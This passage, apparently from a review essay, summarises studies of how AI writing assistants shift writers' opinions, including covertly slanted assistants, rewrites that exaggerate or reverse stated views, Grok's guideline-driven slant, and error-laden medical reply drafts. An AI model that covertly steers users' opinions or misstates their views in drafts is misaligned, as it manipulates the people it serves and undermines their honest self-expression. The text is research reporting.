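The failure also bears on the worry that participants were trying to please the researchers. People who have just read that the assistant is biased can guess much more easily what the study is about. If participants had been adjusting their answers to suit the researchers, a more obvious purpose would probably have changed the result in one direction or the other, but it apparently made little difference.

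### Reading in place of thinking

None of this shows what goes on while people write. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed each person while replaying the session on screen. The interviewer paused at each suggestion to ask what the person had been thinking.

Most participants began with their own memories, such as friends they had made online during the pandemic. When they paused to think about what to say next, the software suggested a sentence. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one. They went from asking themselves what they thought about social media to asking whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is far easier to answer. Several accepted anything that did not contradict their views. One had planned to write mainly about the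 benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

People then personalized the text they accepted by swapping "however" for "but", cutting a phrase, or adding an example from their own lives. They usually left the main idea in place. Even those who rejected a suggestion often wrote an argument against it, so the suggestion still determined their subject.

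These participants felt in control throughout because they could refuse or delete anything. One noticed having moved away from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because it would have been easy to undo. Another denied being influenced because they had turned down some suggestions. But refusing suggestions doesn't show a writer which ones the assistant left out. Dana can delete the sentence about the normal scan, but that won't tell her the assistant never suggested one about painkillers.

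The interviews contain some of the most direct evidence that good prose lowers scrutiny. One participant reported starting to believe the assistant because its vocabulary and sentence structure sounded like those of someone who had researched the subject. Two said that after about four sentences they were pressing tab without reading the whole suggestion. These accounts fit the theory that readers take polish as a sign of competence. People can be wrong about why they did something, like the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire, but these participants were watching a recording of what they had done.

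#### What the typing records show

Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without an assistant, from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Because this analysis reuses data from that experiment, it shows in more detail how the earlier result came about but does not confirm it with new participants.

Writers with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner than people who wrote alone, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues estimated that if the people who wrote alone had used the same software, their ordinary pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds. Writers with the assistant presumably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging suggestions, which used up much of the time they saved on typing.

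The researchers then used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and keeping in touch with friends. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97. When they counted only words people had typed themselves, the factor was 1.65. The assistant therefore seems to have influenced what people wrote in their own words, which could explain why people who accept no suggestions also shift.

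Those two factors probably exaggerate the effect. The assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about bullying would see suggestions about bullying. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because each person's assistant was assigned at random. People with the critical assistant gave more space to addiction and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one gave more to contact across the world. Both groups also covered a narrower range of ideas than people who wrote alone.

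### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. The results still make some explanations more likely than others.

The simplest explanation is that people learned something, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed list of arguments did not work as well as the assistant. A participant might reasonably change their mind after reading a new argument about testing, and the only concern would be that the assistant gave one side. Jakesch and colleagues add that the slant in people's posts was present from the first sentence, whereas learning should build up gradually. This point is less convincing, because a writer can accept a slanted phrase in the first sentence before learning anything.

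The comparison with the list also has a weakness. People saw the list once, before they started, and could skim it. The assistant's suggestions appeared throughout the task, each fitted to the sentence in progress, and were hard to ignore. The assistant may have had more influence because people paid more attention to its arguments, not because they wrote with it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same suggestions at the same moments but letting only half the participants accept the text.

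People might also go along with the assistant as they would with a knowledgeable colleague. Most participants in the social media study credited it with expertise, even when it disagreed with them, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to follow it.

#### Inferring an opinion from the page

According to psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a settled view infer what they think partly from what they do. Someone who has just written four sentences in favour of standardised tests would conclude that she supports them. She would draw that conclusion only if she regarded the sentences as her own, and Bhat's interviews suggest that people do, even when a machine supplied much of the wording.

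If the theory is right, attitudes should follow the slant of the finished text, and people with firm opinions should move least. Jakesch and colleagues report that the assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions. This fits the theory, but it would also fit if people accepted more suggestions because the arguments had already convinced them. People who accepted no suggestions fit the theory only if their own sentences also leaned towards the assistant's side.

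#### Discomfort at having written it

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. A person who has argued for something she does not believe can't take it back, so she may relieve the discomfort by coming to believe it a little. But writers mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with, or at least did not object to, so most of them had little discomfort to relieve.

Dissonance theory also predicts that people shift more when they choose to write the essay, because someone who had to write it has an excuse and doesn't need to change her mind. When 39 laboratories tested this on 4,898 people, those who freely agreed to write against their own view did not shift more than those who had little choice. Writing against their own view did affect people's attitudes, compared with writing about something neutral. So writing does seem to change the attitudes people report,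 but perhaps not for the reason the theory gives.

#### The arguments that come to mind

Biased scanning is the idea that a person who writes for one side searches her memory for that side's arguments, so those are the ones that come to mind when someone asks her opinion. Bhat's topic records show something close to this, since people made more arguments like the assistant's in their own words.

An early version of the theory held that paying people more to argue against their own view would make them engage more with the opposing arguments, a process called biased scanning, and so change their minds more. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* reports two experiments in which the size of the payment affected neither scanning nor opinion change. But in one of them, people who had time to hear only half of the material listened mainly to the arguments against their own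 view, which they would need. The results count more against money as a cause of biased scanning than against biased scanning itself.

Biased scanning would also explain why warnings failed. Warning people that the assistant favoured one side does not give them the other side's arguments, so they still have mostly one side's arguments in mind when they take the survey. Telling Dana that her software leans towards refusals would not remind her of the painkillers. Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, which would at least bring to mind some arguments that did not come from the software.

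One test would be to ask half of the writers to list the best arguments on both sides after they finish writing and before they give their opinion. If the shift comes from the arguments people have in mind, the list should shrink it. If people infer their opinion from what they wrote, the list should help less, because the essay hasn't changed. The explanations also differ on how long the shift should last. Arguments that are only temporarily in mind should lose their effect fairly soon, whereas someone who has concluded that she supports testing might go on supporting it.

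### Beyond a single session

The co-writing experiments measured people's opinions in the same session as the writing, so they can't show whether the shift lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their study was probably temporary, and that regular use of a slanted assistant might have a larger effect than one short task.

The best evidence on both points comes from chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday purposes. In an early test, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to be positive about social media with some participants. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, close to the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found on the same subject.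 Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10.

The main experiment concerned universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on it whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single open argument with a chatbot at the end, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

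One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise it did not shift more, even though they received more than twice as many of its arguments. Attitudes also did not clearly drift further over the weeks. Both findings count against the idea that slanted suggestions add up over time. However, nobody in this experiment was writing an argument, and a chatbot's passing remark is a weaker influence than a sentence that a person reads, judges and signs.

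Velez and colleagues also show that the co-writing results might exaggerate the effect on public opinion, because those experiments made everyone write about the assigned subject. Suppose that a slanted assistant changes the answers of 10 per cent of the people who use it to write about a policy, and that one voter in 50 uses it this way before a vote. It would then change the answers of 0.2 per cent of voters, which would matter only in a very close contest.

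The results also call for caution because the researchers made their assistants as one-sided as they could. Most products are less consistent, and their slant may vary by subject. But Naaman said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that bias deliberately built into AI tools has become "a very plausible scenario", and the experiments show what a company or government could achieve with a few hidden words. The models are also old. A current model would probably follow the hidden instruction more reliably than GPT-3, for which the researchers had to repeat it at every sentence, and might offer better arguments. Nobody has repeated these co-writing experiments with the same subjects and a range of models, so the effect of better models is unknown.

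Caseworkers at a benefits office deal with the same subject all day. If their software leans towards refusals, it does so for all of them, so a second opinion from a colleague who uses the same tool is less independent than it appears. But Dana also has a file and rules to apply, while the people in these experiments were giving opinions on broad questions with nothing to consult. The file might protect her from the software's influence, or it might give the software more true facts to select from.

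## Experiments on approving a draft that speaks for you

Suppose the benefits office asks its staff whether to keep using AI drafts. Dana gives a chatbot a few notes, and it writes a paragraph for her to send in under her own name. She needs the rule book to check a letter to a claimant, but to check this paragraph she needs only her own opinion, which she knows better than anyone. We might therefore expect people to be unusually good at checking drafts that speak for them.

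### Two paragraphs to choose from

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each one, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph using only the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked the writer to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

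Writers edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were slight. They preferred the AI's paragraph in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63 per cent) and their own in 708 (16 per cent), with no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. In 52 per cent of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

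Writers edited fewer than 30 per cent of the paragraphs even when the AI had received only their rating. A model given only a rating, such as 70 out of 100 for agreement with compulsory vaccination, has to supply the reasons itself, and most writers let those reasons stand as their own. Many were probably reasons the writer had just listed, since the same arguments recur on familiar issues. Others may have been new to the writer but acceptable, like the suggestions that Bhat's interviewees accepted because they "weren't wrong".

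The low edit rate matters only if the paragraphs misrepresented the people who approved them.

### How the writers came across

The researchers had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without telling them that AI was involved. About ten people read each one. The researchers then compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI paragraph the writer had approved, including any edits. They left out cases where the writer preferred their own version, since those AI paragraphs would probably never have reached a reader.

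The writers also rated how acceptable they would find various changes in how they came across. Both columns below use 100-point scales, and 50 in the right-hand column means writers were ambivalent.

| Impression on readers | Change with the AI's paragraph | Writers' acceptance of such a change |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
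| More extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also rated the writers 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic, and slightly less angry. They were more likely to think the writers were educated, well-paid native speakers of English. The three models produced very similar changes, so a writer could not have avoided them by switching from one model to another.

Writers whose own paragraphs sounded among the least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence from the AI, while those who already sounded very confident gained fewer than three. Some of this gap may be chance, since a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers the first time would tend to score higher the second. But if most of it is real, AI drafts misrepresent writers with doubts the most.

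### Attempts to remove the distortion

In a second study, Röttger and colleagues warned some of the 669 writers about these effects. The warning popped up before the writer edited the AI's paragraph and again before the final choice, and the writer had to acknowledge it each time. One version said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and writers less open to changing their minds. Another mentioned only the welcome effects, such as clarity, and a third mentioned both. A fourth group saw no warning. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it to their own.

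In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to change the drafts instead. The AI always worked from the writer's list of reasons, which had produced the most exaggeration in the first study. Without a remedy, readers judged the AI's paragraphs 7.4 points more extreme than the writers' own. When the researchers added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining the problem and telling it to preserve the writer's position, the gap fell to 6.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

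Generating ten versions of each paragraph and choosing among them did reduce the distortion, by more than half, to 3.4 points. The researchers trained one model on the ratings from the first study to predict how extreme readers would find each version. A second model used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The software then showed the writer the version that came closest to the second prediction, penalizing exaggeration more heavily than toning down.

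Writers liked these more faithful drafts less, preferring the AI's paragraph to their own 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent without the filter. The filter also removed about a quarter of the gains in confidence and clarity. To readers, a writer who sounds surer also tends to sound more extreme. A company that judges its writing assistant by how often people accept its drafts would have reason to reject the filter.

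### Did the writers know what they were approving?

These results could mean that the writers understood what they were approving and thought it better worded than their own attempt, or that they never noticed that the draft overstated their views.

Several findings suggest that writers knew what they were approving. They had their own paragraph in front of them, and many said the AI's expressed their opinion better. They also turned down the filtered versions more often, so they were responding to differences between drafts. They may have accepted a slight exaggeration in exchange for much more information. Seeming more extreme might even help them. In a later study with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than unassisted ones. Another 802 readers, who could share 20p with a paragraph's author in the hope of a return, gave AI-assisted writers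 about 1.6p more.

Röttger and colleagues found that both advantages were larger for the pairs of paragraphs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions most. They take this as a sign that distortion, rather than AI help itself, makes the writing persuasive. But the AI also changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and that weakness may partly explain the larger advantages.

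People's own paragraphs can also misrepresent their opinions, since someone who struggles to find the right words may sound less sure than she is. A more confident draft would then represent her more accurately. The researchers tested this by comparing readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves. Readers judged the writers less accurately from the AI's paragraphs than from the writers' own. So the writers who said the AI had expressed their opinion better seem, on average, to have been wrong about how they would come across.

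A deliberate trade-off is also harder to believe because the researchers had invited writers to edit. They could have kept the AI's structure and softened its claims, but few did. Softening a paragraph takes work, though, because the exaggeration is spread through it. Dana can correct a deadline by changing two digits, whereas making an argument more tentative might mean rewording every sentence. *Bias in the Loop* found that people checking an AI's labels let more errors through when they had to supply the correction themselves.

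Röttger and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude from the failed warnings that ignorance probably doesn't explain the writers' choices. The warnings described what AI tends to do, not what it had done to the paragraph on the screen, so a writer could believe the warning, look at her own draft and see nothing wrong with it. An average shift of 4.5 points is hard to see in one paragraph, and measuring it took thousands of readers. Each group that saw a warning also had only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

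The evidence seems to fit a mixture of the two readings. Writers probably judged whether the paragraph took the right side, gave acceptable reasons and read well, and their approval on those points was genuine. They paid less attention to how strongly it stated their view. An experimenter could test this by asking writers to predict where readers would place them from each paragraph, then showing them the real ratings and letting them choose again. If writers had knowingly accepted the exaggeration, they would predict that readers would see their views as stronger than they are, and the ratings would not change their choice.

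Participants had little at stake, as in many of the advice experiments, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may read more carefully when they have more to lose.

### What an approver would have to catch

#### A push towards one side

Exaggeration leaves a writer's position recognisable, but a rewrite can also push everyone towards the same side, strengthening one person's argument and weakening another's. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested nine language models for this effect. They asked the models to improve Twitter posts about subjects such as abortion, feminism and climate change, and explicitly told them to preserve the voice and meaning of the original. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered its users a similar tool for improving posts.

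The researchers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with software trained on posts that people had labelled. They counted only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, because users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their view. Even so, Google's Gemma 3 model shifted posts on every subject in this set, towards "in favour" on all except atheism. The other models mostly showed similar patterns.

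Even if software of this kind mistakes clearer wording for stronger opinion, it should do so equally for posts on both sides, which would not produce an average shift in one direction. The models' answers to questions about their views would not have reliably predicted the direction either. Models tended to push posts towards the opinions in their answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.41), and on atheism their answers were favourable while they pushed posts against it.

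No human approved these rewrites, so the study shows only which changes a person would have to catch. It assumes that people would notice a reversed position and miss anything smaller. The low edit rate among Röttger's writers makes that assumption plausible.

If people do miss such shifts, the effects could build up as they read and respond to one another's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the views their contacts seem to hold, which the AI has altered. Call the weight on the original view *s*, for stubbornness. The AI moves each expressed opinion part of the way to a fixed point of its own, and *m* is the share of the original that survives. If everyone is equally stubborn, everyone uses the AI, and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the average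 opinion eventually shifts by the AI's initial bias multiplied by

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, people put a weight of 0.3 on their original view (s = 0.3), and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.70 (m = 0.9). One round of rewriting shifts the average expressed opinion by 0.03. The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so the average opinion ends up about 0.057 higher. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, only some of whom used the AI, the multiplier reached 8.9. These simulations assume that AI users accept every rewrite and that readers never discount what they read. The multiplier would shrink if people rejected some rewrites, as Röttger's writers did.

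A platform can also change the slant through its instructions to the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok explains a post to readers. Across 78 posts on abortion, Grok supported the positions of posts against abortion more often than those of posts in favour. The difference largely disappeared when they deleted one guideline telling the model to challenge "mainstream narratives". Readers see the slanted text directly, without approval from the person who wrote the post.

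#### A changed conclusion

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that LLM revisions changed the meaning of essays in ways a careful author should be able to see. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave three models the same essays and comments and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

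In one essay, a student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion. The new sentence was grammatical but contradicted itself. Because it kept the familiar words, an author who skimmed it could miss the change.

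The researchers measured how far each revision moved an essay by converting the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The students' revisions were small and varied in direction, while the models' were larger and mostly moved the essays in the same direction. Style also affects this measure, so it can't show in how many essays the argument changed. The models changed the style a great deal. Even when asked for minimal edits, they removed about a third to a half of the pronouns, which tends to make the writing less personal.

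Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 hardly used it for writing, and 12 refused to let it write anything. The others relied on it heavily, and their essays were 69 per cent more likely to stay neutral than those of people who wrote alone. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote alone.

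The comparison is weaker than one based purely on random assignment, because the people with a chatbot chose how much to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness have less to say and more reason to let the chatbot write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. The satisfaction result has the same weakness, but it shows that people can notice that a text doesn't sound like them and still be content to submit it.

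The same paper includes some evidence from people with more at stake. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, are not allowed to have AI write their reviews, and senior colleagues can see their names, so their reputations are at risk. A detection program nevertheless classed 21 per cent of the reviews for 2026 as machine-written. When a paper had one human review and one machine-written review, the machine-written one gave a score about a point higher on average. The reviewers who used AI may have been more lenient to begin with, and the detector can make mistakes.

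#### Too extreme or too neutral?

Röttger's readers found AI-assisted writers more extreme, whereas Abdulhai's heavy users produced more neutral essays. The two results may be compatible, because the models received different information. Röttger's models had a rating, a list of reasons or a paragraph that showed the writer's position. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on money and happiness may never state a position, and the model then tends to present both sides. If this explanation is right, a model can make a person with a mild opinion seem either more extreme or more neutral than she is, depending on how much she tells it.

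*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the first half of this account. The researchers told a language model to argue for one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", on one of 112 debate topics. A second copy of the model then read the argument and tried to identify the position. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the second copy correctly identified the two strong positions at least 98 per cent of the time, but "agree" only 15 per cent of the time and "disagree" 14 per cent. Across the nine models tested, the second copy commonly read mild positions as strong ones.

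A small comparison with human readers on one topic suggested that part of this drift comes from the model that reads the argument. People might also struggle to write a paragraph that conveys "agree" and not "agree strongly". Röttger's design deals with that problem better, because it compares the AI's paragraph with one by the same person. Liu and colleagues had more success with instructions when they told GPT-5.4 to compare its draft with the intended position and let it reason for longer. The share of positions that survived rose from 59 to 78 per cent, which still left more than a fifth for someone else to catch.

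### Approving a statement for a group

When a draft speaks for several people, each of them can check only part of it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system that writes such drafts. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. They tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

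The procedure worked like this:

1. Up to five people privately wrote short opinions on the question.
2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' votes, predicted how each member would rank them, and the software selected the winner of this simulated election. It repeated the process to produce several statements.
3. The members ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
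4. The software used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members ranked those.
5. The members chose between the winning statements from before and after the criticism.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers asked one person in each of 75 groups to act as mediator and offered a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators.

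The researchers also had 155 outsiders rate the statements. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view. They saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the members' opinions fairly or included the minority. The machine's advantage lay more in clarity than in fairness to what people had said, which is uncomfortable for anyone worried about polish.

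#### Changes of view

Groups ended up less divided. The researchers subtracted the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split four to one scored 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such switch in every five groups. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

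Another 372 people read one another's opinions without any group statement, and their groups did not become less divided, so exposure to other views probably doesn't explain the change by itself. The AI may not be essential either, since the researchers saw similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won. Having a single text presented as the group's view seems to matter. It might persuade people by offering a good compromise, or simply by showing them what their group thinks.

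At the end of each round, participants also said which text best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement in 66.6 per cent of rounds and their own original paragraph in 33.3 per cent. They reported no change of view in 60.3 per cent of rounds, so in at least 27 per cent they reported no change and still chose the group statement over their own paragraph. Röttger's writers made a similar choice, although here the alternative was a few sentences written in five minutes. No blind readers checked whether the group statement conveyed the person's view better.

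The experiments included checks for bias in the machine. Its first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and its revised statements gave them 0.36. Groups that saw more statements leaning one way did not clearly move further that way. Views also converged in a sample of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. For example, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

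### What a vote can show

These votes establish that people like the statements, but it is less clear that they test whether people scrutinize them. A person can say which of two statements she prefers without checking either for mistakes. The system also selects statements that it predicts members will endorse, so high endorsement shows that its predictions are good but isn't independent evidence that the statements are faithful.

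In one experiment that comes closer to a test, all 245 participants wrote criticisms and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that had used the criticisms and one that had not. They preferred the statements that took their comments into account, even allowing for length. So people do respond to whether a draft reflects what they wrote. But using the criticisms made the statements better from the participants' point of view, and the researchers never inserted a false claim about the group to see whether anyone objected.

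Members would also have had trouble spotting one, because they wrote in private and saw only the group statements. Suppose Dana, Omar and Ruth use the system to reply to their manager about AI drafts. Dana asks for more time per letter, and Omar suggests random checks. If the statement includes a claim that some staff want to stop checking altogether, each of the three can assume that one of the others made it. All three may then endorse a claim that none of them made. They could also all vote for a statement that staff support AI drafts "with suitable safeguards", even though it omits Dana's and Omar's requests.

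Published criticism has focused on trust and on the goal of agreement. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but probably not how many choices its designers had made about training and ranking. If Cohen and Kugelberg are right, some of the endorsement was deference to the source. Putting a person's name on half of the machine's statements would show how much of it was, but Tessler and colleagues do not report such a test.

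Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private, when deliberation should mean reasoning together. He adds that its design puts too much value on agreement. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* similarly argues that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as success. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe argues that treating consensus as the target of discussion misreads Habermas, who saw it as a condition of good discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without sharing all of it. That is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but it makes the votes an even weaker check on content, because someone who approves a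 statement on the grounds that the process was fair has less reason to ask whether the text is right.

The problem grows with the size of the group. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone could tell whether a statement summarising 1,000 opinions is partly based on opinions the model invented. They also warn that aiming for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. They propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in stages that anyone can inspect. They also suggest showing people how the system expects them to vote, so that they can correct it. Only Dana could catch the software's mistaken assumption that she was content with "suitable safeguards", and seeing her predicted vote would let her do so.

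Both proposals require participants to read more. *Habermolt* (2026) describes human attention as the limit on such systems, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf instead. A person with such a representative would have less to read, but also fewer chances to notice that it had overstated her view.

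## Experiments on finding errors in polished drafts

Researchers can plant errors in a draft to learn whether readers look for mistakes, which preference votes don't show. But almost no one has planted the same errors in both rough and polished text to test whether polish makes readers miss them.

### Doctors replying to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on one of the commonest kinds of AI draft, a reply to a patient's online message. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the set-up. Twenty practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

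- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the errors in four AI-generated drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis, and one corrected all four drafts.

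Seven to nine physicians (35 to 45 per cent) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A clinic that took edits as a sign of checking would have assumed that those four had checked the draft carefully.

Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 15 of the 20 said the drafts were safe to use. Only one physician in the study had not sent a patient an error, so at least 14 of those 15 had. A clinic that tried such a tool and asked its doctors whether it was safe would probably get a similarly reassuring answer.

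Every participant in the study replied with a polished draft, so it cannot show how many of the errors the drafts caused, let alone how many their polish caused. The draft is clearly responsible for the misspelled medicine, since a physician writing from scratch would be unlikely to misspell it in the same way. But a busy physician might overlook a blood clot or ketoacidosis even without a draft, just as Lyell and colleagues' medical students missed many prescribing errors without computer support.

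Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons why physicians missed errors, including tiredness, automation bias and a decline in vigilance because most of the drafts were fine. Physicians who read about a stomach bug may also have stopped considering other diagnoses. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also unclear whether doctors would do better or worse at work. Having real patients might make them more careful, but serious errors would probably appear in a smaller share of drafts than the experiment's four out of 18, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

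### A rough proposal and a polished one

Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software, did vary how polished the draft was, in an experiment it published on its own website in 2026. Its researchers asked 903 office workers to review a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It included a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website rather than by the number of requests.

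The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The first was rough. The second was a polished version in which AI had corrected the grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. The third was the same polished version, marked "Status: Early Draft", with a request for feedback.

People who read the polished version without the label were 22 per cent less likely than readers of the rough version to point out the missing plan, and 15 per cent less likely to point out the wrong measure. Atlassian gives only these relative drops, not the share of each group that found each flaw, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If half the readers of the rough version found the missing plan, 39 per cent found it in the polished version. With about 300 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. If only 10 per cent found it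 in the rough version, the figure for the polished version would be 7.8 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce. Atlassian calls the drop significant but publishes no margins of error.

#### Slower reading

People spent 62 per cent longer on the polished version and read it 31 per cent more slowly, which rules out the obvious explanation that they skimmed it because it looked fine. These figures imply that the polished version was also 12 to 24 per cent longer, depending on how Atlassian calculated reading speed.

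This kind of polish therefore seems to have made the text harder to read, whereas fluency theory is about text that is easier to read. People may have missed the flaws because extra words and jargon hid them, or they may have read every word but assumed that someone had already thought the proposal through. About 64 per cent of readers of the polished version believed the author had put in a lot of effort, which Atlassian says was 1.7 times the share for the rough version.

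#### The "early draft" label

The label marking the proposal as early helps to separate these two explanations, because it left the jargon in place. Atlassian reports that the label almost entirely removed the effect of the polish. Without it, readers of the polished version were 18 per cent less willing to give feedback than readers of the rough version, and the label brought their willingness back to the same level. The share who considered the proposal highly finalised fell from 37 to 21 per cent. If jargon alone had hidden the flaws, the label should have made little difference.

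However, the label came with a request for feedback, and nobody read the rough version with the same request. People probably criticize any draft more when asked for feedback. The label and the request may therefore have increased criticism in general, by enough to offset the harm from the polish, without changing what caused that harm. Atlassian also does not report separate detection figures for the labelled version.

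Atlassian seems to have counted a flaw as found only if a reviewer mentioned it. Reviewers answered open questions, and a language model classified their answers. A reviewer who noticed the missing plan but thought it was too late to mention it would have counted as not noticing it. Part of the apparent drop in scrutiny may therefore be a drop in willingness to point out problems in work that looks finished.

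That might also explain why polish affected some groups more than others. Detection fell steeply among people under 30 and entry-level staff but hardly changed among managers and people over 45. Atlassian attributes the difference to experience, which is plausible, but junior staff may also be more reluctant to criticise a colleague's finished work. The company does not say whether it planned these comparisons in advance, and comparing more groups makes a chance difference more likely.

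Atlassian's experiment is still the most direct evidence that polish makes people report fewer errors. But it used only one proposal, so the result might depend on how the AI rewrote it. The result also may not apply to Dana, who knows that a machine wrote her letter. Atlassian's reviewers were judging a colleague's work, and many took the polish as a sign of the colleague's effort.

### Editing with and without a source label

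Readers often can't tell whether a machine wrote something. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people made 2,318 judgments about news texts and could not distinguish machine-written texts from human ones. A label naming the source therefore gives readers new information. They might then read with more scrutiny because they remember that language models invent facts, or because they no longer take good prose as evidence of a careful author.

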